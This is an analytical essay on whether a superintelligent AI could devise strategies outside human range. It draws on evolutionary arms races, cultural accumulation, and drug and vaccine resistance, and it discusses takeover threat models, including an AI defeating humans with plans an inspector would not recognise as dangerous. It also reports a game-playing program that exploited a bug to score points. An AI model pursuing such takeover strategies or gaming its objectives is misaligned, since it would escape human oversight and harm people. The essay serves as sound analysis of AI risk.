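# Could a superintelligent AI find solutions outside the range of human strategies?

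## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Planning is one of those tasks, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, expected such a system to be extremely good at it. The question is whether its plans would all be strategies humans already use, carried out faster and with fewer mistakes, or whether some would be of a kind that no human had considered or prepared for.

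People who expect AI to find strategies humans haven't considered usually start from human history. Bostrom's essay credits human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the same point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft that humans "invented the battleground" on which they defeated lions and wolves, rather than matching them claw for claw. By the same reasoning, an AI far more capable than humans could defeat us by means for which we have no defence. It would be like a player who leaves the gameboard while the opponent is planning the next move, and does something elsewhere that makes the position irrelevant.

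The answer matters for catastrophic risk because people build defences against the strategies they can imagine. If a superintelligence had effective strategies they had not imagined, a defence could pass every test its designers devised and still fail the first time it was needed.

A strategy space is the set of all courses of action available to an agent in a situation, including those nobody has thought of. In tic-tac-toe, the space is small enough that a child can learn the useful part of it. In a war or a computer network, nobody can list the whole space, so people plan for the part they have noticed. An arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement provokes a counter-improvement by the other. For example, spammers reword their messages, filter makers adjust their filters, and the spammers reword again. The race continues as long as each side can see what the other has done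 and counter it in time. A superintelligence might end an arms race by using a strategy its opponents have not thought of, or by finding one that has no counter.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of superintelligence often treat two claims as one, though either can be true while the other is false. The first is that an AI could act outside the set of moves that humans consider. The second is that it could find a general solution, meaning one method that solves a whole class of problems, or that holds against every counter-move, so that it doesn't need to respond case by case.

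A program can find moves that people hadn't considered without finding a general solution. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games but sometimes that's by cheating* (2018) described a program that learned to play eight Atari games through evolution strategies, a technique that gradually mutates the way the program plays, keeps the changes that work and discards the rest. In the arcade classic Q*bert, the program found a software bug that yielded points and a way to progress through the game by a carefully planned suicide. Someone designing a fair contest at Q*bert would probably not have planned for either. But the bug is useless in a different game, and a programmer who hears about it can fix it and let the contest go on as before.

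Tic-tac-toe shows the reverse, because its general solution consists entirely of familiar moves. Perfect play guarantees at least a draw, whatever the opponent does. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that humans can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too, so even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A superintelligence would therefore have no advantage over that human.

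Perfect tic-tac-toe play is general in the sense that no counter-move defeats it. A solution can also be general in the sense that one method solves a whole class of problems, which Yudkowsky illustrates in the 2008 chapter with cancer. Curing cancer is a popular aim of philanthropy, he observes, but a well-disposed AI equipped with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) would not necessarily adopt the same aim. Perhaps the problem is better seen as biological cells not being programmable. Solving that problem would cure cancer, diabetes and obesity as special cases. Medicine now needs separate research and drugs for each disease, and a method for making any cell behave as specified would make much of that work unnecessary.

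This thought experiment is hedged with a "perhaps" and assumes a technology that nobody has. It gives no reason to think that solving the general problem would take less effort than solving the special cases one at a time. It does show that a general solution need not be unthinkable. Any biologist understands the sentence "Cells are not programmable," and some already work on small parts of the problem, but humans lack a method for solving the whole.

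Solving a class of technical problems also differs from beating an opponent, because people can plan a response and a disease such as diabetes cannot. A method that solves a hundred engineering problems is unbeatable against people only if they cannot copy it, block it or strike before it is ready. The outcome that worries writers on catastrophic risk therefore requires both claims to hold in a strong form, with the AI finding a general solution that humans do not have and cannot counter. A long list of programs that surprised their designers would support the claim about unconsidered moves but add very little support for the claim about general solutions.

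### Three grades of strategy

The claim that an AI could outdo human strategy also has three versions of differing strength. They are worth distinguishing because it is easy to defend a strong version with evidence for a weak one.

Grade one is better use of known strategies. A calculator does the same arithmetic as a clerk but makes fewer errors. Similarly, an attacker who tirelessly tried every published technique against every machine on a computer network would be using only known methods. Grade one can still be decisive, since the side that makes fewer mistakes wins many contests, but a defender at least knows which strategies to prepare for.

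Grade two consists of strategies that nobody had thought of but that anyone can follow once shown. Board games provide clear examples. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) cites evidence that human Go players improved significantly after a machine innovation, and reports that chess grandmasters could apply strategic concepts extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. The same paper calls game-playing a rare case of machine-discovered strategies shaping how humans solve problems, so these examples may not be typical. In an arms race, a grade-two strategy gives its owner a lead until the other side sees it and works out a reply. Even a short lead can be enough if the first use decides the outcome.

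Grade three consists of strategies that we would not recognise as working even if someone showed them to us. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century homeowner who wants a cooler house. The owner could understand a plan to bring in water from the nearby river and run it over the surfaces of the house. But if shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without a working model or an explanation, the owner would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because its operation depends on facts that nobody then knew, including the relation between pressure and temperature and the use of electricity to drive a compressor. Yudkowsky calls an agent with options of this sort strongly cognitively uncontainable. Reading such an agent's plans offers little protection, because an inspector could have the full design of a grade-three strategy and see nothing in it worth stopping.

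The air conditioner example leaves grade three ambiguous. The eleventh-century owner lacks knowledge. He will feel the cold air if someone switches the machine on, and the sketch will make sense to him if he learns enough physics. More radically, an observer might lack the capacity to understand, so that teaching would help no more than it would help a dog understand refrigeration. Both cases count as grade three because the observer doesn't recognize the strategy at first, but they require very different things of the AI.

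### Which form of superintelligence each grade needs

Definitions of superintelligence mostly describe how much a system can do, not how it does it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) set the threshold at exceeding every human at almost every mental task, and added that AI had not yet reached it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) started from a similar definition, admitted that it was vague, and distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

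A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed computer emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present cognitive system across many general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Bostrom says its intelligence should exceed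 human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

In a narrow field, a system can use known strategies better than humans do without any of the three, as calculators and chess programs show. Across all fields, speed would be enough, since a fast human-like mind could go through every familiar option before its opponent had finished considering one. Bostrom expects speed to help most with long chains of sequential steps, and collectives to help most with tasks that split into parts many workers can do in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could at least as well, because it would avoid the overhead of dividing up the work and communicating. The guide considers one possible exception, the variety of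 knowledge and approach within a group, but answers that a single fast system could vary its approach too.

Strategies that are new but easy to follow could come from any of the three forms, or from a system that is not superintelligent. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than a human overall might still search a region of the strategy space that humans handle badly. The Q*bert program fits that description. A surprising move is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence. MegaEarth should produce many such strategies, and its geniuses, being human, could explain them to other humans. It is less clear whether its output would grow in proportion to its population. A commenter on the reading-group guide objected that the world now has perhaps a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century but nothing like a thousand Mozarts, and blamed the limited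 capacity of a community to notice and absorb new work. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Either explanation implies that a million times as many people would produce much less than a million times as many ideas, though one participant conceded that the evidence for all the competing explanations, including his own, tended to be anecdotal.

Grade three includes cases where the observer lacks knowledge and cases where the observer lacks capacity. If only knowledge is missing, speed or numbers might suffice, because a system that did science far ahead of us would have facts we don't. Bostrom's system, which does a millennium of work in a day, could get from eleventh-century science to the air conditioner in about a day if thinking alone were enough. That is doubtful, because the science involved depended so heavily on experiment.

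If the observer lacks the capacity, the AI needs qualitatively better intelligence. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge illustrated why by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Bostrom likewise thinks there may be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve but that no loosely organised collective could, however large, unless the collective first made itself smarter. He leaves open whether speed might be enough. Such problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check independently, and might require concepts too deep or complicated for humans to discover or use. He suggests that some kinds of strategic thinking may involve such problems.

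Bostrom uses two comparisons to argue that the quality of intelligence is distinct from its speed and from the number of minds working together. The first is with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than humans, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but none of them reasons abstractly as humans do. The difference seems to come from the particular architecture of the human brain rather than from speed or numbers. The second comparison is with people who have a narrow deficit such as congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Their condition suggests that ordinary human talents depend on specialised circuitry, so there could be further talents for which no human has the circuits. These comparisons support the idea that minds differ in kind as well as in amount, but both compare normal human abilities with lesser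 ones. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has experience of intelligence above the top of the human range, and the existence of lower levels does not establish that there are higher ones.

These requirements apply to what a system can do with the mind it has, which Bostrom calls its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do after building something better. Given time, a superintelligence of any one form could develop the technology to create the others, so an AI that started with only speed might still find grade-three strategies by designing a successor with quality superintelligence. By the same reasoning, Bostrom adds, present-day humans have just as much indirect reach, provided we can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

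## How humans outran biological arms races, and where they did not

Yudkowsky's remark that humans invented their own battleground implies that other species compete on one they did not choose. Evolutionary biologists' research on competition between species helps explain why humans got ahead of lions and mammoths but not mosquitoes or bacteria.

### Why predators and prey tend to keep pace

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, the chance of extinction within any one group of organisms stayed about the same through time. A lineage that had lasted millions of years was no safer than a recent one. This is odd if natural selection keeps making species better suited to their surroundings. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are improving too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the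 character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

Foxes and rabbits illustrate the mechanism. Foxes born slightly faster than others catch more rabbits and raise more cubs, which inherit some of their speed, so the average fox becomes faster over many generations. Slow rabbits then die more often and fast rabbits leave more offspring, so the average rabbit becomes faster too. Both species end up faster, but the foxes catch about as many rabbits as before.

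In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs asked what could give one side the advantage in such a race. One of their answers, the life-dinner principle, comes from a fable of Aesop in which the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for a meal. A rabbit that loses the chase leaves no more offspring, but a fox that loses can still breed. Being slow therefore reduces a rabbit's number of descendants more than a fox's, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits, which if anything favours the prey.

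None of this guarantees a balance. Dawkins and Krebs describe arms races as unstable, and the endings they consider include the extinction of one side and cycles that never settle. We can no longer observe the races that ended in extinction, so the living world looks more balanced than its history was. Still, several things make it hard for a predator to get far ahead of its prey. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* stresses that changes in traits such as speed involve trade-offs. Longer legs may break more easily and bigger muscles need more food, so at some point extra speed leaves an animal with fewer offspring. A predator that depends on one kind of prey also goes hungry as that prey becomes scarce, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. And because both sides improve through the same slow process of inheritance and selection, neither can develop a weapon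 in ten years that the other would need ten thousand years to counter.

Red Queen dynamics, in which species continually adapt to one another, may be less common than their fame suggests. In a simple model of three evolving species, all three adapt continuously in only a small minority of the possible outcomes.

### Attacks invented within a lifetime

In 1987 John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a way of life in which they use reasoning, language and cooperation to defeat the evolved defences of other species. UCSB's *Forever Fresh…from the archives*, a short introduction to their paper, describes the human method as "surprise attacks" that get around those defences.

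The psychologist Steven Pinker set out the argument in more detail in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism's body, and organisms evolve defences against being eaten. Animals rely on speed, stealth or armour, and plants on poisons and bitter chemicals. Other plant-eaters overcome the poisons by evolving livers that break them down better. Humans soak, crush or cook the plant, and they find out which method works by reasoning about causes and experimenting. People can develop these methods within a lifetime, but other organisms can improve their defences only over generations, when useful mutations arise by chance and the organisms carrying them outbreed the rest.

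He illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö hunt armadillos. An armadillo's burrow lies several feet underground, can run for many yards and has several entrances, which protects it well against an animal that digs or gives chase. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn crusty material from old termite nests at the entrance, fan the smoke inside, find the other exits by the smoke that comes out and seal them with earth. Then they listen at the ground and dig. Once, after several holes had missed, a hunter knotted the end of a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it so that his companions could hear the knot knocking below. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the ground to mark the distance, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

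Any person can follow this plan once someone describes it, so among humans it is a grade-two strategy. But the armadillo cannot learn about termite nests and measured vines, however often hunters use them. A strategy can therefore be easy for one side to understand even if the other side can never understand it.

Pinker attributes this success to language and cooperation between unrelated people as well as to individual reasoning. Know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. A hunter who tells someone where armadillos live still has the information afterwards, which makes knowledge unusually easy to trade.

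### Clever individuals or accumulated culture

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) think even this account gives too much credit to reasoning. *The cultural niche* argues that humans succeeded through cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people passed on and improved over generations until no individual could invent it alone. The paper accepts that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but doubts that anyone is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. To survive a winter in the central Arctic, for instance, you would need to sew caribou skins with a waterproof double stitch, build a snow house with an entrance tunnel below the level of the main room, carve a stone lamp that burns seal fat, and know how to find a seal's breathing hole and wait beside it.

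The two accounts predict different things about what people understand. If techniques come mainly from individual reasoning, at least some users of a technique should know why it works and be able to reconstruct it. If techniques come mainly from accumulation, people will often rely on ones they cannot explain, and will lose them when the teachers die.

Boyd and colleagues' best-known evidence is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845, which carried a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from the tinned food. The Netsilik people had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive there. In 1903 the Norwegian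 explorer Roald Amundsen arrived, asked the Netsilik to teach him, spent two winters there and survived. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had a much smaller crew to feed and no lead poisoning, but it suggests that intelligence and a strong motive are poor substitutes for instruction.

The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is harder to explain away. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They remembered these tools but failed to reinvent them for about forty years. They had every reason to want them, since the local streams were full of char and they could not hunt caribou. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their shrinking population began to grow. They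 had lost and regained the knowledge while the people, the place and the need stayed much the same.

Individual reasoning might also damage some techniques. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and making it safe takes long leaching and toasting. Richerson and Boyd point out in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A sensible cook who dropped the tedious steps because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family. In Fiji, pregnant women observe taboos against eating the fish most likely to contain toxins. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share these taboos but give quite different explanations for them.

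Evolutionary models show that copying does not make a population better off if all it does is save individuals the effort of discovery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right technique brings in 10 units of food, that working it out uses up 3, and that copying uses up none. Someone who works it out gains 7. While copiers are rare, they copy people who have worked it out, gain the full 10, and leave more offspring. As they multiply, they increasingly copy each other, and when conditions change some of them pass on a technique that no longer works. Copying stops spreading when it yields the right technique only 70 per cent of the time, because copiers then average 7 as well. The whole population therefore averages 7, the same as before anyone copied.

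Copying raises the average only if it also helps people create knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it does this partly by letting each generation start from the previous generation's best design. Small random changes to a reasonably good bow improve it about half the time, while large ones nearly always make it worse, so improving a good bow is much easier than designing one from scratch. People can also combine the shape of one bowmaker's bow with the sinew lashing of another's, without knowing which feature made either bow shoot well.

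The Greenland kayak rudder is an example of this process. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters found that their kayaks drifted off course before they could put down the paddle and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work. Over the next fifty years, small improvements led to the modern design. Reimer reasoned about causes, as Pinker would expect, but the decisive step was an accident, and many people contributed to the finished device.

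Individual ability still matters. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* presents a model in which social learning takes hold only among agents of intermediate ability, because the least able have no companions worth copying and the most able don't need to copy. The opportunity to watch others matters too. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, estimate that a male chimpanzee may see about 20 different adult males use tools in his lifetime, against more than 300 for a hunter-gatherer. They blame dominance hierarchies, which keep chimpanzees from watching each other closely, more than any inability to imitate.

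The two accounts may not be direct rivals. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, distinguish explanations that name a problem of fixed size from those in which each response helps create a larger problem. They class the cognitive niche as the fixed kind, which could explain why a lineage crossed some threshold, and cumulative culture as a candidate for the growing kind, which could explain why change continued. They also note that human braincase volume has declined since the end of the Pleistocene, about 11,700 years ago. Braincase volume is only a rough guide to intelligence, but almost everything we would call technological progress happened during that decline. Better brains may have been necessary for humans to begin outrunning other species, but the size of their lead seems to be mostly the product of accumulated culture. Any comparison with a single machine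 has to allow for the fact that this lead belongs to populations with a shared memory.

### Schmachtenberger's symmetry argument

Cultural accumulation can be decisive without producing anything very complicated. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals without cultural learning. Culture gave humans an advantage because it produced useful tools much faster than genetic evolution could.

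In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks about the future of civilisation, bases a general argument on this difference in speed. Mutations affect lions and gazelles at similar rates. When lions become a little faster, they eat the slowest gazelles, so the next generation of gazelles is faster too. Both sides therefore improve together, and the ecosystem stays roughly stable. Tools and language break this symmetry because people can change an idea much faster than a species can change its genes, and because only one side changes. If lions became a thousand times faster before gazelles could respond, they would eat every gazelle and then starve. Humans avoided this because they could make different tools and move elsewhere after overhunting one environment.

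The argument relies on the same mechanism as Pinker's and adds a prediction of instability. Its weak point is the claim that mutation is spread evenly, since species differ enormously in breeding speed and population size. The thousandfold lion is also an illustration rather than a measurement.

Schmachtenberger adds that the symmetry also fails within our own species. The strongest lion may be twice as dangerous as the median lion, while the head of a nuclear state can kill vastly more people than an ordinary citizen. But he also says that when one group deploys a new technology, rivals see it, take it apart and build their own versions. Unlike gazelles, people can copy a weapon, so technology may have ended our arms race with gazelles while accelerating the one between people.

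### Two generations of elephants

A rough calculation shows the difference in speed. A large mammal such as an elephant has about 25 years between generations. The hunters took fifty years to get from Reimer's first experiments to the finished kayak. In that time the animal would have two generations in which to evolve a response.

Breeders estimate the effect of selection with the equation R = h²S. S is the difference in a trait's average between the animals that survive to breed and the whole population before selection. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose that wariness of humans has a heritability of 0.3, and that hunters kill so many of the least wary animals that the survivors average half a standard deviation above the original herd. The next generation gains 0.3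 × 0.5, or 0.15 standard deviations. After two generations, or fifty years, the gain is 0.3, which makes the average animal as wary as one at the 62nd percentile of the original herd. If safety requires the wariness of the original top 2 per cent, about two standard deviations above the average, the herd needs 13 generations, or roughly 330 years.

The herd may die out before it evolves a defence. Hunters can wipe out a species that breeds slowly without hunting it very hard. In an invented example, if a population can grow by at most 5 per cent a year and hunters kill 7 per cent, it shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, and 100,000 animals fall to about 100 in 340 years. The defence would evolve at about the same time as the herd died out.

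If the hunters never changed their method, stronger selection or lighter hunting would let the prey win. In 330 years, though, hunters could develop six new methods, each taking as long as the kayak did, and a new method might make the inherited defence useless. Hunters can also change faster than that, as the Polar Inuit did when they adopted the reintroduced tools at once. But animals can learn to avoid hunters within a lifetime, which the equation leaves out. Hunters keep their advantage because they can change methods again before the prey have finished adapting to the last one.

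### How far ahead humans are

Modern hunting and fishing show the results. *The unique ecology of human predators* (Darimont et al., 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that predators kill each year. Humans killed adult prey, which produce the next generation, at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators, and exploited fish and land carnivores especially heavily. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (Darimont et al., 2023) found that people capture or kill about 15,000 vertebrate species, roughly a third of those examined. Over comparable areas, people take up to 300 times as many species as other predators do. Much of this is for medicine, pets and other uses rather than food.

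Total body mass is another measure of the human lead. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and marine mammals about 40 million. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and our livestock about 630 million, so wild mammals make up about 6 per cent of the total. These figures show how far the lead has grown now that humans have farms, engines and global markets, but they can't show how much of it came from hunting skill.

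The oldest evidence is more disputed. Most of the largest land mammals outside Africa, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, disappeared late in the Pleistocene or soon after it. Pinker reports the view that prehistoric humans caused significant extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem. The timing gives this some support. Boyd and colleagues put people in Australia by 45,000 years ago and close to the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. Both continents lost most of their large mammals around or after people's arrival. The lineages that disappeared had survived many earlier swings between glacial and warm periods. Lemoine and colleagues (2023) compared extinctions worldwide with climate records and human spread, and concluded that humans explained the pattern much better than climate did.

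Stewart and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for North America. They estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates and found that declines in large mammals correlated with changes in temperature but not with growth in human numbers. Such estimates depend on which bones survived and which ones researchers chose to date. The elephant calculation also suggests that overhunting does not require dense human populations, so the missing correlation with human numbers is weaker evidence for climate than it looks. The case of New Zealand is simpler, because its moa, giant flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries of Polynesian settlement without any comparable change in climate. This shows that people with simple technology could exterminate large, slow-breeding animals, but not that they did so everywhere.

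### Where the race goes on

Species that breed quickly have far more generations in which to adapt than elephants do. In fifty years, elephants go through two generations, mosquitoes that take a month per generation go through 600, and bacteria that divide once an hour go through 438,000. Small organisms also exist in huge numbers, so each generation contains many more mutants for selection to act on.

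Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, report that most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin just six years after it was introduced. At one division an hour, six years is more than 50,000 bacterial generations. Elephants would need about 1.3 million years to have as many. Similar resistance has followed the vast majority of drugs. The World Health Organization's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 per cent of the bacterium and drug combinations it monitored.

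Malaria involves two arms races, because both the parasite and the mosquito that carries it evolve. The World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025* estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. Bed nets treated with pyrethroids, a family of insecticides, are among the main defences, but 48 countries have confirmed mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids. In parts of Africa, the parasite is also becoming resistant to the main drugs. A reader commenting on a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in The Argument used the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* as an objection to the whole argument from human dominance. The reader wrote that humans would be glad to see it extinct but are nowhere close to making that happen. The reader gave no figures, but the malaria figures support the point.

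Bacteria and mosquitoes keep up with insecticides and drugs such as penicillin without understanding them, because a few happen to differ in ways that let them survive. An unintelligent opponent can therefore overcome human strategies if it makes enough attempts quickly enough. Even so, Kennedy and Read note that drugs and vaccines continued to bring substantial public health benefits after resistance first appeared.

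### Why resistance to vaccines is rare

Drugs and vaccines both kill or suppress huge numbers of microbes, so both should favour any microbe that can survive them. Yet resistance usually appears soon after a new drug, while most human vaccines have kept working for decades or longer. Kennedy and Read attribute the difference to when a treatment acts and how many parts of the microbe it attacks. They reject the explanation that viruses, the target of many vaccines, are worse at adapting than bacteria, because influenza viruses and HIV quickly become resistant to antiviral drugs.

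Doctors usually give a drug after the patient feels ill, when the microbe has already multiplied into a large and varied population. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance. In rodents, tuberculosis vaccination reduces the peak number of bacteria 100- to 100,000-fold. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduces the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Fewer copies of the microbe produce fewer mutations, and a partly resistant microbe may die out before it can infect anyone else.

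A drug also tends to block one step in one chemical process, while a vaccine exposes the immune system to several of the microbe's proteins, each with several places where an antibody can attach. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. The set differs from person to person, so a variant that escaped one person's antibodies would encounter a different set in the next person.

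The benefits of acting early and attacking several targets multiply. Suppose an infection contains 10 billion bacteria and one in 100 million resists a certain drug. The patient already carries about 100 resistant bacteria when treatment begins. If a second drug attacks an unrelated target and resistance to it is equally rare, one bacterium in 10 million billion resists both, and only one patient in a million would carry such a bacterium. Starting treatment when there are only 10 million bacteria makes the risk a thousand times smaller again. The expected number of microbes that resist every attack is Nμᵏ, where N is the number of microbes, μ is the chance that a single microbe resists a given attack, and k is the number of independent attacks. Acting early reduces N, and adding targets raises k. Doctors use the same principle when they treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs together.

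In the laboratory, the measles virus readily escapes a single type of antibody, but it has not escaped the vaccine, which provokes many types at once. This comparison is close to a controlled test because the virus is the same in both cases. An inability to mutate therefore can't explain why the vaccine still works.

The theory also predicts that vaccines will fail when one of their advantages is missing, and the known failures mostly fit. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, so it could keep evolving inside vaccinated birds, and it undermined two generations of vaccine. In farmed fish, the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* escaped a vaccine through single mutations that stopped it building a flagellum, the tail it swims with, and so changed several of the vaccine's targets at once. One strain of pneumococcus escaped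 by acquiring the genes for a different outer capsule from another strain. In cases like the last two, k appears large but is effectively one.

It is easier to fit an explanation to past failures than to predict new ones, and there are few past failures to learn from. Kennedy and Read (2018), in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*, could review only six suspected cases. Seasonal influenza is also an exception, because the virus changes so quickly, with or without vaccination, that the vaccine has to be updated regularly.

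Even so, the comparison shows fairly exactly what makes a solution general against an evolving opponent. The solution must leave the opponent few chances to try alternatives, and escaping it must take several changes at once, with no single change that is enough. It also helps if the solution attacks something the opponent cannot do without. Kyrou and colleagues (2018) used this last principle against the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. They built a gene drive, a genetic modification that passes to nearly all offspring instead of half, to disrupt a gene that females need to develop normally. The targeted part of the gene barely varies in nature, presumably because most changes to it are harmful. In cages, the drive spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the population collapsed without evolving resistance. Wild populations in Africa are vastly larger than the hundreds of mosquitoes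 in a cage, so resistance has many more chances to evolve there.

This kind of generality depends on how the opponent searches. Evolution has trouble reaching a defence that needs five changes if each change is useless without the other four, because nothing preserves the first until the others arrive. An opponent that plans can make all five together. A vaccine that holds against every variant evolution is likely to produce might therefore fail against one designed by an intelligent adversary.

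### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that deliberate infection with cowpox, a mild related disease, protected people against smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Kennedy and Read argue that eradication succeeded because no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people.

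The smallpox vaccine had both of these advantages. It worked before infection, and because it was a live virus closely related to smallpox, it gave the immune system many targets. Smallpox also infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return later, and its rash made patients easy to identify.

Smallpox vaccinators did not have to reach everyone. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, and a fraction v of people are immune, each patient infects 5 × (1 − v) on average. When v is above 80 per cent, that number falls below one and the disease dies out. In the final campaign, which began in 1967, health workers often succeeded with lower coverage by finding each patient and vaccinating the people around them. Every chain of infection they broke also reduced the amount of virus in the world, and so the chance that a resistant strain would appear.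 Widespread use of an antibiotic tends to make resistance more common, because it favours resistant strains wherever they already exist.

Jenner had an effective method without knowing what a virus was, much as Fijian women avoided dangerous fish without agreeing on the reason. Eradicating smallpox worldwide still took 184 years. It required a vaccine that could survive tropical heat, a reporting system that reached remote villages, and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

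Vaccination has since controlled many other diseases, but it has been less effective against some, such as malaria, which lacks most of the traits that made smallpox possible to eradicate. Infection with malaria gives only partial immunity, so people can catch it repeatedly. Many carriers have no symptoms, and mosquitoes spread the parasite between people. The malaria vaccines now in use prevent some cases and save lives, but they do not stop the parasite from spreading.

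## Whether the human case is a guide to AI

Humans beat mammoths and armadillos because people could change their methods faster than those animals could evolve defences. The argument from human history to superintelligence treats this as a precedent. It has three premises:

1. A modest change in our ancestors' minds produced an enormous gain in what they could do.
2. AI development could produce a similar gain, this time above the human level.
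3. Humans would be as unable to respond to such an AI as slow-breeding animals were to respond to humans.

If all three are true, an AI could defeat us by methods for which we have no defence.

Critics dispute different premises. The economist Robin Hanson denies that a change in individual minds explains human power, which he attributes to a great many small innovations. Paul Christiano and Quintin Pope doubt that AI development would repeat the human gain in power. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful, while AI developers select for usefulness all along. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that the gain came from starting to pass knowledge on, which can happen only once. A simpler objection to the premise that humans could not respond is that they build AI systems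 and can watch them at work, whereas mammoths were never in that position with humans.

Much of this debate concerns how suddenly AI will improve, which the participants call takeoff speed. Speed matters to strategy because people have more time to see new methods and work out replies if AI improves gradually. By a "slow" takeoff, Christiano, who argues for one, means that world economic output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At growth of 3 per cent a year, a doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than most economists expect.

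### What hominid evolution suggests about returns

Yudkowsky (2013) defends the first two premises in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much an investment in better thinking returns. A mind that gets better at designing minds can use each improvement to make the next, and the outcome depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. He borrows the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms.

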